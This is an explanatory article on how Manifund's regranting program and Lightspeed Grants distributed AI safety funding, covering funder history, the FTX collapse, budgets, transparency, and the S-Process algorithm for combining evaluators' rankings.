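# Manifund Regranting and Lightspeed Grants: Spreading AI Safety Funding Across Many Small Decision-Makers

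## What gap in AI safety funding were these programs meant to fill?

Manifund's regranting program and Lightspeed Grants both began in the summer of 2023. At the time, most charitable money for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, passed through a small number of people at a few funders. Both programs tried to change this by spreading funding decisions among more people. Manifund gives individual experts, called regrantors, budgets of other people's money to award as they see fit, and each award is called a regrant. Lightspeed Grants invited applications from the public, had about five evaluators rank them, and used an algorithm to turn the rankings into one set of grants.

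### Whom an applicant could ask

In mid-2023, AI safety projects had three main sources of funding. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran about two grant rounds a year, funded mainly by Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) accepted applications at any time and made many small grants to individuals. All three had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a tally built largely from the funders' own databases, gives a rough idea of their relative size. The table also includes the FTX Future Fund, which had collapsed by then.

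| Funder | AI safety grants in 2022 | Median grant |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $73 million | $265,000 |
| FTX Future Fund (February to August) | about $32 million | no figure |
| SFF | about $7 million | $216,000 |
| LTFF | about $5 million | $23,000 |

Open Philanthropy had by far the most money but very few people to give it away. Ajeya Cotra, who led its technical AI safety grantmaking, wrote in an Open Philanthropy post in October 2023 that until the week before, she had been the only person there focused mainly on that work. She estimated that its technical AI safety grants came to about $25 million in 2022 and thought that more staff could easily double that amount. She had not found time to open an application form or get to know academics who might move into the field. In another post that year, Cotra wrote that she held requests to start an organization to a higher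 bar than requests for, say, a PhD stipend, because seed money for young and inexperienced founders often led to complications.

The LTFF had an open application form, and the number of applications rose sharply. It received 878 applications and funded 263 between March 2022 and March 2023, compared with 211 received and 34 funded in all of 2020. Asya Bergal published these numbers in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* as she stepped down as chair. She wrote that the fund's managers generally gave it three to ten hours a week on top of other jobs, and that she thought it had failed to stay fast and reliable under the workload. One remedy she raised was turning the fund into a collection of independent regrantors.

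Applicants mostly heard nothing back. One person who had applied at the end of April 2023 wrote, in a comment under a grant report by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), that two emails had gone unanswered in four months. The fund had meanwhile put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar, and the applicant could not tell whether theirs was among them. Oliver Habryka, who had spent years evaluating grants for the LTFF and SFF before he launched Lightspeed Grants, complained of needlessly complicated forms and of "donor chicken", in which several funders like a project and each waits to see whether another will pay. Austin Chen, who started Manifund, called the funding of effective altruist projects "overly centralized, opaque, and glacial" in *Manifund Regranting Program*.

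People disagreed about whether money or people to judge grants were scarcer. In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, mostly on word of mouth, that grantmakers had gone from lacking good projects to lacking money within a month or two. A commenter on the post had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they thought they had too few qualified grantmakers to distribute money fast enough. Both descriptions were accurate, but for different funders. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was spending about $1 million a month and had slightly less than that in reserve on July 3, according to its *April 2023* (2023) report. By mid-September, Linch (2023), one of its managers, no longer thought it was very short of money for the next six months. The shortage of people to judge grants lasted longer. Replying to a critic of Open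 Philanthropy, Peter Favaloro, who later joined Cotra in making technical grants, agreed that limited grantmaking capacity had held back its technical AI safety funding for a year or two.

### The two newcomers

Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site Chen had co-founded, where users bet play money. Early in 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander asked the company to build a site for a round of small forecasting grants, and Chen hired Rachel Weinberg to build it. In July they launched regranting on the same site, through the company's charitable arm, Manifold for Charity. Manifund had about $2 million to allocate over six months, including $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. It started with 14 regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000. The donor nominated those with $400,000, and Manifund's staff picked those with $50,000.

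Habryka led Lightspeed Grants, a project of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. He opened applications in June 2023 with a planned budget of $5 million, and the program's single round distributed about $9.6 million. The main funder was Tallinn, who was already funding SFF. Habryka described the new program as a kind of SFF spinoff, meant to create competition between ways of distributing the same donors' money, and he used none of the evaluators from the SFF rounds held around the same time. Applicants whom SFF had turned down could therefore be considered by different people, although most of the money came from the same source.

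The programs' organizers saw each other as allies. Less than 12 hours after Manifund announced its regrantors, Chen applied to Lightspeed Grants for $500,000, mostly to give budgets to "offbeat" people whom the existing donor might not have chosen.

### Three earlier experiments

On its website Manifund credits three predecessors: the FTX Future Fund's regrants, SFF's speculation grants, and Fast Grants.

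The closest model is the Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's main philanthropic vehicle for projects about humanity's long-term prospects. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (February 2022) introduced a first cohort of 21 part-time regrantors, on the grounds that large funders do not always know of the best opportunities. By April the program had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and over $100 million set aside for a six-month trial. Regrantors found the projects and dealt with the recipients, while staff screened each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and it partly randomized who took part.

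By mid-June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 168 regrants worth about $31 million, including 60 AI grants worth $11 million. Manifund's launch post put the program's total at about $100 million, which is close to the sum set aside but far above the last published count. Most regrants were small, with 110 awards of under $50,000 totaling $2 million. Most of the money went to 11 awards of $500,000 or more, which totaled $23 million.

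One of the fund's examples shows what it hoped regranting would do. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity full time. Leach had a pending job offer from a law firm. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it.

The fund's staff thought they would not otherwise have known about a majority of the regrants. They also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion any special weight. If both judgments are right, regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects, and only occasionally for backing something the staff would have refused. The program also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, in which over 1,700 applications had led to 69 grants. However, more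 than half of the regrantors had made no grants. The fund made this assessment itself, a few months into the program, before most of the funded work existed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) speculation grants are smaller in scale and still running. *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* describes volunteers with personal budgets who can fund applicants between regular rounds. Each volunteer's budget later grows or shrinks depending on how those grants are judged in the regular round. An early *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* put the combined budgets at about $4 million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of the first to receive a budget. In January 2022, he told readers of *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (Aaronson, 2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities more or less as he saw fit, and invited them to apply.

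Fast Grants funded research on COVID-19, not AI. According to Fortune (2023), the payments entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen conceived it on a five-minute call in March 2020 because they feared that the US government's medical research agency would be too slow to fund such work. It made its first awards within 48 hours, with 20 reviewers and four part-time staff. a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Cowen, Collison and Hsu, 2021) reports a survey of recipients in which 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped up their work by a few months. Recipients have reason to overstate how much a grant helped. Because Fast Grants relied on a pool of reviewers, it is better evidence that a small team can move quickly than that individuals should have their own budgets.

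### What the collapse of FTX changed

The Future Fund had planned a systematic review of its regranting for October 2022. In November FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's whole team resigned, warning that many committed grants would probably go unpaid (Fortune, 2022). Some recipients never got the money the fund had promised, and others tried to return their grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

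The loss was large for such a small field. By the estimates in the table above, the Future Fund supplied more than a quarter of what the four funders gave to AI safety in 2022, although some of those grants may never have reached anyone. Its former applicants then turned to the remaining funders. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a pause on most new longtermist grants, which fund work on humanity's long-run future, including AI safety. When Open Philanthropy ended the pause in January 2023, it also raised its bar for funding, partly because a fall in Meta's share price had reduced its own resources. Cotra spent her first months in the job on applicants whom FTX had left without funding. At the LTFF, Bergal saw applications increase as each decision became harder, and the fund's new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier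 in 2022.

Chen knew the defunct Future Fund regranting program as a recipient, since Manifold Markets had received $1 million through it. He kept the idea of giving regrantors personal budgets but changed much else. Manifund published every name, amount and reason, whereas the Future Fund had declined to publish its list of regrantors. Manifund also didn't pay its regrantors, because Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments to regrantors had created bad incentives.

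### Why many small deciders might do better

Whether a little-known researcher is worth six months' salary depends on things that seldom fit on a form, such as how the person works and whether they finish what they start. A former colleague may already know this, while a foundation officer has to find it out. In its 2026 fundraising appeal, Manifund adds that any one grantmaker's view is limited by their network, location and expertise. Cotra's description of her own job supports this. She thought a good team should keep up real relationships with the most promising 5 to 30% of the people and groups in its field and hear of most plausible newcomers, and she wrote that her team fell far short of this. When Open Philanthropy offered to match donations to the LTFF in 2023, its statement in the EA Funds announcement also gave its own possible blind spots as one reason to support other grantmakers.

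Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This can be true even if the professional has better judgment, because by then they have already funded the best projects they know of.

A toy calculation shows how much work this reasoning can do. The numbers are an illustration and come from no funder's data. Suppose that a person's best grant is worth 1, the second best 1/2, the third 1/3, and the k-th 1/k. One professional who makes ten grants then produces

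1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93.

Ten people who each make only their first grant produce a total value of 10. If each part-timer's grant is worth only 30% of a professional's grant of the same rank, the ten together produce 3.0, still slightly more than the professional would produce by making all ten grants. On these assumptions, the best arrangement is for the professional to make three grants, worth 1.83 in total, and for part-timers to make the other seven at 0.3 each, because the professional's fourth grant would be worth only 0.25. The total is then 3.93, so the argument supports adding regrantors to a foundation more strongly than replacing its staff.

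The result is sensitive to how fast the professional runs out of good projects. If the value of each grant declines more slowly, with the k-th grant worth 1/√k, the professional's ten grants add up to 5.02, and part-timers need half the professional's quality to match that total.

Overlap in the projects the ten know about matters more. The calculation counts a separate set of projects for each of them, but friends and colleagues tend to know the same people. Suppose instead that the ten form a few circles of equal size, that everyone in a circle knows the same projects, and that they coordinate well enough never to fund the same project twice.

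| Separate circles among the ten | Value of ten grants at professional quality | Quality the part-timers need to match one professional |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 29% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 100% |

If all ten decision-makers share a single circle, spreading the funding among them gains nothing, and nothing offsets any shortfall in their judgment. A lack of coordination makes this worse, because all ten may rush to fund the same project.

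Commenters on Manifund's launch post objected that choosing regrantors with similar networks would defeat the program's purpose, and its staff conceded that the first cohort was extremely centered on the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area. A former LTFF manager, replying to Bergal, had a related doubt about money that moves mainly within existing social circles under little supervision. The Future Fund's figures are mildly reassuring about overlap between regrantors and staff, but they don't show how much the regrantors overlapped with one another. Most of its regrantors were also inactive, which is another problem for the model because it assumes that everyone with a budget makes that valuable first grant.

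## How does a grant get made through Manifund's regranting program?

In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues wanted money to test a research idea called developmental interpretability. They planned to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training and compare it with what researchers find in the finished network. Four of Manifund's regrantors gave them $143,200, as Jesse Richardson recounts in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, and the group went on to found Timaeus, an AI safety research organization. This grant is easy to follow because the proposal, the amounts and the regrantors' comments are all public.

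### From donor to recipient

A grant starts when a donor gives money to Manifold for Charity, the registered US charity that runs Manifund. The donor can let Manifund's staff divide it up, choose regrantors from the site, or nominate new ones. Donors can't withdraw money they have given to a regrantor's budget, and Manifund's *Ways to give* rules out a donor veto over individual grants because it says the extra coordination would be burdensome and would barely improve the grants. Donors who dislike a regrantor's choices can give their next donation to someone else.

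About $100,000 of the Timaeus money came from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The program's anonymous first donor had funded his budget. The other three regrantors, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, had smaller budgets, which Manifund funded mainly from a general support grant from SFF. Some of Timaeus's initial funding therefore probably came from SFF, which later gave Timaeus $500,000 directly.

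Regrantors find projects in two ways. Anyone can post a proposal on the site for regrantors and ordinary donors to consider, and about 150 projects did so in 2023. Chen spent half of his regranting budget on such proposals. Regrantors can also seek out projects themselves, which they generally prefer, according to Manifund's review of 2023. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, asked the research group Forethought to apply before giving it $200,000. Joel Becker and Renan Araujo invited nine people with ties to China to apply for small research scholarships. Hubinger already knew Hoogland from mentoring him in MATS, a training program for new AI safety researchers.

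Either way, the project gets a public page. Applicants fill in a form explaining how they will use the money and what they have done on similar projects. In their proposal, Hoogland's team promised to look for abrupt changes during training, sort the network's weights by their role in each change, and check the results against structures that other methods find. The team planned to write papers and expected to know by the end whether the approach "has legs".

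The regrantor then commits a sum and explains the decision on a form with headings for the points in favor, their main reservations, how they settled on the amount, and any conflicts of interest. Hubinger wrote that he believed the team was "quite capable of tackling this problem", and Weinberg and Kidd added money partly because of his endorsement.

Some of these explanations are thorough. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI, gave $10,530 to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former intern of his, to write introductory material on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind developmental interpretability. Gleave was unsure that the theory would help with AI safety. He wrote that grand theories of deep learning come along every so often and rarely work out, and that the grant was not an endorsement. He also checked the pay, which came to about $91,000 a year, between a US doctoral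 stipend of around $50,000 and the $140,000 or more that one AI safety nonprofit paid its researchers.

Other regrantors write little or nothing. Manifund's public dashboard of every regrant, *Where regrantors give*, lists 25 contributions by individual regrantors to the eight projects that received the most in the 2025 cycle. It quotes a reason for 19 of these contributions but not for the other six, one of which was $30,000.

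Next, Manifund's staff check that the project is legitimate and legal and that it fits Manifund's charitable mission. Under Manifund's program rules, registered charities and individuals can receive regrants, and so can companies that pass further checks. Manifund's charitable status generally rules out funding political campaigns and lobbying. The rules don't limit subject matter, but they set a higher bar for projects in which the regrantor is involved. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but expects to defer to the regrantor often. In what looks like an older version of the rules, Manifund promised to "strongly defer".

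This review mainly protects the charity's legal position, while the regrantor judges the grant's merit. One regrantor's approval is usually enough if money is left. At the end of 2023 the money had run out, and Manifund turned down two recommendations it would otherwise have approved.

Once staff approve a grant, the money appears in the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient asks to withdraw it. Manifund gets a grant agreement signed and makes the bank transfer. It acts as a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations and passes them on to people or projects without charitable status. A sponsor is useful because many wealthy donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that mostly pay only registered charities and can't easily pay for an independent researcher's plane ticket or six months' salary. Scott Alexander, who ran his own grants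 round in 2021, wrote "Sending money is terrible" and had Manifund handle the payments for later rounds.

Manifund asks little of recipients after it pays a grant. In its review of 2023, it admitted that regrantors and recipients seldom had much contact after a grant. Some recipients do report back publicly and candidly. In a *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* posted on Manifund, one team that had proposed four projects wrote that it had never published the results of one and had not built the detector planned for another.

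### Budgets and donors, year by year

| Cycle | Regrantors | Budget per person | Pool | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 at launch, 16 in the year-end review | about $50,000, or up to about $400,000 | about $1.8 million | an anonymous donor; SFF's grant to Manifund for most of the small budgets |
| 2024 | no published count | $225,000 in the one case known | $1.5 million planned | not named |
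| 2025 (April 2025 to June 2026) | 10 announced, 13 took part | $100,000 or more | $2.1 million | not named |
| 2026 (plans) | 10 to 35 | $50,000 to $200,000 to start | depends on fundraising | outside donors and some regrantors themselves |

The regrantors' budgets in 2023 were ceilings, and together they came to more than Manifund had. Five regrantors could each spend up to about $400,000, or $2 million in total, from a shared pool of $1.4 million. Another 11 could each spend up to about $50,000 from a pool of $400,000. Manifund expected some of those with small budgets to drop out or do nothing, and some did. For most of the year it looked as though much of the larger pool would go unspent too. Then several regrantors made recommendations in the last weeks of December, and the money ran out.

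Gleave's public ledger shows how far actual spending could be from a budget. Manifund credited him with $400,000 in 2023, and he awarded $35,530 of it. Manifund took back the rest, apparently in the spring of 2024, and gave him a new budget of $225,000. About seven months later, he had spent a little under half of that.

It isn't clear who paid for the 2024 round. Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, an early-2024 application for operating money, announced a second round of $1.5 million for April but did not name the donor. In September 2023, the first round's anonymous donor had reviewed its grants, found them somewhat better than expected, and was open to renewing. The sum was also the same as in 2023, so the same person may well have paid again, but this is a guess. Regrantors seem to have spent less than planned. Manifund's dashboard shows $5.1 million in regrants from 2023 to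 mid-2026, and subtracting about $1.9 million for the first round and $2.0 million for the 2025 cycle leaves roughly $1.2 million for the 2024 round.

Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced that year's first ten regrantors, but it did not name the donors. Three of the ten, Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu, do not appear in the cycle's list of 146 grants. Others joined later, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in total. The dashboard lists 14 people, two of whom gave only $100 each.

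### Who gets a budget

Manifund wants to recruit people with "taste, dealflow, and hustle", as it put it in a 2026 post. Taste is the ability to pick good people and projects, ideally shown by having been right early. Dealflow is investors' jargon for a steady supply of opportunities, which a manager or mentor may get through their job. Hustle is the energy to find projects and keep helping the people who run them.

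Manifund emphasizes energy because of its experience in 2023, when the anonymous donor chose highly credentialed regrantors. They turned out to be busy, and even $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. They made fewer grants than the regrantors with $50,000 and talked less with other regrantors. Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants. By 2025 Manifund wanted regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the work. In 2026 it kept that as the ideal but added that quite busy people could also do well if their jobs brought them good leads.

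Manifund invites some regrantors and accepts applications from others. In the week after the 2023 launch, 15 people applied, and Manifund took on two and shortlisted four. Most regrantors have worked at AI companies or led AI safety groups. A 2023 Manifund funding proposal lists Anthropic, OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MATS among the places its regrantors came from. The 2025 group included Nanda, Becker of the AI evaluation group METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Apollo had received Manifund money before Hobbhahn became a regrantor.

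Manifund considers where potential regrantors live and which subjects they know, because it wants to reach projects that others don't see. For the same reason, it mostly avoided professional grantmakers in 2025. It made an exception for O'Gara, who worked at the philanthropic adviser Longview, because Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000 and a personal budget would let him make smaller ones. He is one of the three regrantors who made no grants. In 2026 Manifund nevertheless became more interested in professional grantmakers, and wanted to invite some from Coefficient Giving and Longview to fund projects too small or too unusual for their employers.

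The 2026 post lists 34 people Manifund would like as regrantors, though not all had agreed. Fifteen had been regrantors before, and at least four others had received early funding through Manifund. The category for people with unusual networks lists only one person, a college student on leave to work at Constellation (an AI safety center in Berkeley), though Manifund writes that it wants more. So the early complaint that regrantors all knew the same people is still partly justified.

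Manifund wants to give more money to regrantors who have chosen well. It increased Hubinger's budget during 2023, and Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reports budget increases of $50,000 for two regrantors within a month of the launch. The basic plan for 2026 would start 10 to 15 people at $100,000 each and hold back the remaining quarter to half of a $2 million pool for those who made exciting grants. A larger version would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each.

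However, nobody can know within a month, or even a year, whether a research grant has succeeded. The early raises must have rewarded activity and choices that looked good at the time. Longer records now exist, but Manifund has admitted that it finds regrants hard to assess, because the experts who make them are chosen for knowing more than its staff do. SFF can judge speculation grants against its regular rounds, but Manifund relies on its staff's impressions. In 2026 it also asked an AI model, Claude, to rank its past regrants, and used most of the top picks in its fundraising appeal.

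### What publishing is for

When Manifund launched the program, Chen told a commenter that ideally almost no information would be private, except perhaps dangerous knowledge such as how to build a bomb. He put the chance of Manifund changing its policy of openness within a year at about 30%. The policy is still in place, and Manifund still tells people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders.

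Publishing gives regrantors a track record that donors can inspect and lets others in the field see what experts think is worth funding. It also helps recipients raise more. Hoogland thought the public comments on his project played a significant role in later grants from SFF and others, though he could hardly know how SFF would have decided without them. A clearer case is a survey of AI safety research that Gavin Leech wanted to update in 2024. Nanda and Kidd gave him $9,000. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy then learned of the project from a Manifund post and added $5,000, and other donors on the site gave $12,000. Manifund later wrote that Coefficient Giving had funded "the rest" of the survey, which overstates its share.

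Recipients give up some privacy in exchange. Anyone can read what Farrugia-Roberts was paid and why Gleave had doubts about his subject. Richardson, writing for Manifund, publicly worried that one recipient, SaferAI, was growing too fast for its leaders' level of experience. At the launch, a commenter who had worked with the LTFF thought that only donors should see some details, such as those of a grant for medical expenses. Another commenter pointed out that applying is much riskier for someone with a rare name, whom an employer can find with one search, than for a John Smith. If the loss of privacy puts people off, Manifund will get fewer applications from those with the most to lose, and its public records can't show who decided not to apply.

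Manifund has also relaxed the rule. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then one of its regrantors, gave the research group Epoch AI $200,000 to pilot a new AI benchmark. The page said very little about the project, for confidentiality reasons. Richardson counted this against the grant, partly because other funders couldn't learn anything from it and he couldn't tell whether the benchmark would help companies build more capable AI.

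### Regrantors who bring their own money

In 2026 Manifund began inviting people to become regrantors by funding their own budgets, with a minimum of $50,000. These donors make their own grant decisions, while Manifund signs the agreements, sends the money and acts as fiscal sponsor. The donors can also see proposals posted on the site and discuss them with other regrantors.

Manifund aims the offer partly at employees of AI companies. It thinks many of its best regrantors have come from this group, and that they had good judgment but, until recently, little money they could easily spend. It now wants them to cover part of their own budgets, which it first tried in a program of very small grants run by the AI researcher Leo Gao.

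Someone who pays their whole budget is no longer regranting in the original sense, because no donor is trusting anyone else's judgment. This is closer to ordinary giving with the paperwork taken care of. It could still quickly add many people who decide on grants, but they would qualify by having money, whereas Manifund or a donor picked the earlier regrantors for their judgment. The mixed version keeps some of that selection, because Manifund still chooses whose budget to top up.

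### Loans and investments

Regrantors can also invest in companies. In 2023 Chen and another regrantor, Isaak Freeman, used their budgets to invest $40,000 in Lantern Bioworks, a startup that wanted to prevent tooth decay with modified bacteria. They used a standard startup contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. Manifund separately made two loans of $300,000 that year, to Lightcone Infrastructure and to a trading firm run by Abramovitch, and earned a return on both.

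The sums have since grown. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has used Manifund to invest $400,000 in the company Equistamp and $350,000 in another, Seldon, and to lend $400,000 to the software research lab Ink & Switch. Manifund has also arranged a purchase agreement, in which a donor promised a magazine $10,000 for three long essays. For companies, Manifund prefers these arrangements to plain grants, especially above $100,000, because it thinks they encourage recipients to spend carefully.

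Any repayment or profit generally goes back to the regrantor's Manifund account to be given out again, so one profitable investment can pay for several grants. A regrantor's budget can therefore grow because a company made money, whether or not its work made AI safer.

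## How did Lightspeed Grants turn several people's rankings into one set of grants?

Lightspeed Grants combined its evaluators' rankings using software that ran a version of the S-Process, a procedure Habryka had helped build for SFF. The S stands for "simulation", because funders can see where their money would go before they commit it.

### Applications, evaluators and funders

Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023) invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million and said applying should take one to two hours. Applicants had to explain the project, why they were a good fit for it, and roughly how they would divide the money. Lightcone held a video call every Thursday for people who tend to overthink forms, where they could fill in the application and ask questions. One reader doubted the time estimate because the form asked individuals to budget for self-employment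 taxes, which can take more than two hours to work out. Habryka told the reader to apply anyway. Applicants could edit their answers after submitting.

Individuals and projects without charitable status could apply, and Hack Club Bank acted as fiscal sponsor for those that needed one. The program would consider anything with a chance of substantially improving humanity's long-run future. As a guide, Habryka listed seven past LTFF and SFF grants that he thought were particularly good, ranging from $13,000 for a group developing self-administered COVID vaccines to $524,000 for FAR AI.

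Lightcone and the funders chose the evaluators together. They looked for people with good general reasoning and with networks that included applicants or their references, so personal knowledge mattered, as it did at Manifund.

Funders could read the applications, bring in their own evaluators, or fund an organization directly. They also decided how much money each evaluator would distribute, and could change the amounts or withdraw after seeing the evaluations. In a 2026 conversation with Chen, *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka described this last step as a slider that lets a funder compare what happens if they give nothing, $1 million or $2 million, and then decide. He thought this required much less trust than setting up a foundation and hiring someone to run it.

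### What the next dollar is worth

For each project, evaluators used a graphical tool to draw a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good one more dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve normally falls as funding rises. For example, the first $50,000 might keep a researcher at work, while the next $50,000 might pay for a useful but not essential assistant.

For illustration, suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to one project at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling in a straight line to zero at $200,000. The first dollar to a second project is worth 6, falling in the same way to zero at $120,000. The evaluator's first $80,000 all goes to the first project, because until that point its next dollar is worth more than 6. After that, the two values fall at the same rate, so further money is split evenly. A budget of $100,000 gives the projects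 $90,000 and $10,000, and a budget of $200,000 gives them $140,000 and $60,000.

The curves therefore work for a budget of any size. Evaluators need this because funders set the budgets at the end, and because sharing costs with other evaluators lets each budget fund more.

An evaluator's influence comes from the budget that funders assign them. The software compares each evaluator's numbers only with that same evaluator's other numbers, so multiplying every value by ten would leave the grants unchanged, and nobody can gain influence by being more enthusiastic about everything.

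### Splitting the bill

A footnote in Habryka's launch post sets out the algorithm, which he settled on after trying many variations:

1. The software works out what each evaluator would fund with their budget if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have put money into the same part of a project's funding, they share the cost equally and get the rest back. If four evaluators each give an organization $1,000, each gets back $750, and the organization receives $1,000 instead of $4,000.
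3. Each evaluator spends the refund on whatever they would fund next, still ignoring the others.
4. The software repeats these steps until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, each have $100,000. A wants to fund project X up to $60,000 and then project Y. B wants to fund X up to $100,000 and then project Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's choices alone | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
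| B's choices alone | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| A's final share | $30,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| B's final share | $70,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Final grant | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |

A and B overlap on the first $60,000 for X. Each pays half of it and gets back $30,000, which A spends on Y and B on Z. B alone pays the remaining $40,000 for X, since only B thought X should have that much. If the software had simply added up their first choices, X would have received $160,000, which is $60,000 more than even B wanted, and Z would have received nothing.

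One round of refunds is enough in this example, but more are often needed. If B's next choice were also Y, the two $30,000 refunds would overlap, and each evaluator would get back $15,000, then $7,500, and so on. In the end, X and Y would each receive $100,000.

This removes much of the reason for donor chicken, the waiting game among funders that Habryka had complained about. A doesn't have to find out B's plans or worry that together they will give X too much. A also pays only half of the part of X's funding that they both want to provide.

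Equal shares are less fair when budgets differ, because an evaluator with $50,000 pays as much toward each shared dollar as one with $500,000. Habryka's successor platform instead splits shared costs in proportion to budgets (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026).

The algorithm also couldn't coordinate with funders who weren't taking part, so avoiding double funding between funds still depended partly on applicants. One applicant who was still waiting to hear from the LTFF asked whether to apply to Lightspeed too and cancel one application if the other succeeded. Habryka said that seemed reasonable.

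Funders could change the outcome a great deal by changing the budgets, even if the evaluators' opinions stayed the same. If they moved $50,000 from B to A in the example, X would get $80,000, Y would get $120,000 and Z would get nothing.

### What an evaluator can gain by bluffing

An evaluator can still do better by hiding support for a project that someone else will fund. If A leaves X off the list, B pays for all of X, and A can give the full $100,000 to Y.

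| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rank honestly | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Only A leaves out X | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Only B leaves out X | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Both leave out X | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If both try this, their shared first choice gets nothing, and donor chicken is back, this time among evaluators instead of funders.

Habryka told Chen that the funder moves last and should check whether anyone has ranked a project low because they expected others to fund it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thinks people can play honestly and get good results, because anyone who games the system noticeably will be obvious. He has seen how evaluators behave in four SFF rounds, though he was also about to become an evaluator on Habryka's new platform. His argument works best against crude bluffing. An evaluator may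 rank a popular project low because they honestly think little of it, and the funder needs their written reasons, or a conversation, to distinguish that from a bluff.

### Why one enthusiast is enough

Imagine five evaluators with $100,000 each. Each has a different favorite project that could use the whole budget, and values it at 10 and the other evaluators' favorites at zero. All five value a sixth project at 6. For simplicity, assume these values stay the same up to $100,000.

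A committee that averaged the scores would fund the sixth project first, since its average is 6 and each favorite's average is 2. The Lightspeed algorithm gives every favorite $100,000 and the sixth project nothing. No two evaluators have the same favorite, so none of them gets a refund to spend on a second choice. If two of the five had the same favorite, they would share its cost, and the $100,000 they saved would go to the sixth project.

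SFF intends this. In its results for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that the S-Process generally favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. An unusual project therefore needs only one enthusiastic evaluator. This suits programs meant to find work that a committee might pass over, but one evaluator's mistake can also become a grant. Lightspeed's algorithm has no step that lets skeptics take money away from a project. They could only try to change the enthusiast's mind or persuade a funder to give that evaluator less. SFF lets evaluators publicly disown a grant from their round, although nobody did so in the second half of 2023.

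### Venture grants

The full round was too slow for some projects, so applicants could tick a box to be considered for a venture grant and explain why they needed a quick answer. Lightspeed promised them a response within 14 days, compared with 30 to 60 days for everyone else. Ticking the box carried no penalty, but Habryka asked people to do so only if a faster answer would help them substantially, because capacity was limited. More than 200 applicants asked for a venture grant while staying in the full round.

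When a reader asked why anyone should trust yet another deadline for answering applicants, Habryka replied that he expected to meet it but might do so by rejecting a lot of people. He suggested that people with several ideas enter their main project in the full round and use the fast route for alternatives they might switch to.

Lightspeed let SFF's speculation grantors fund Lightspeed applicants from their existing balances, rather than appointing venture grantors of its own. Habryka had designed the speculation grant system with Andrew Critch, who helps run SFF, and borrowing it was quicker than recruiting a new group. He planned to build a separate one for later rounds.

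A speculation grant counts as an advance on whatever the full round recommends. If a project has already received G dollars and the round recommends R, it gets a further

max(0, R − G).

A project that has received $50,000 gets another $30,000 if the round's recommendation is $80,000. If the recommendation is only $20,000, the project keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more.

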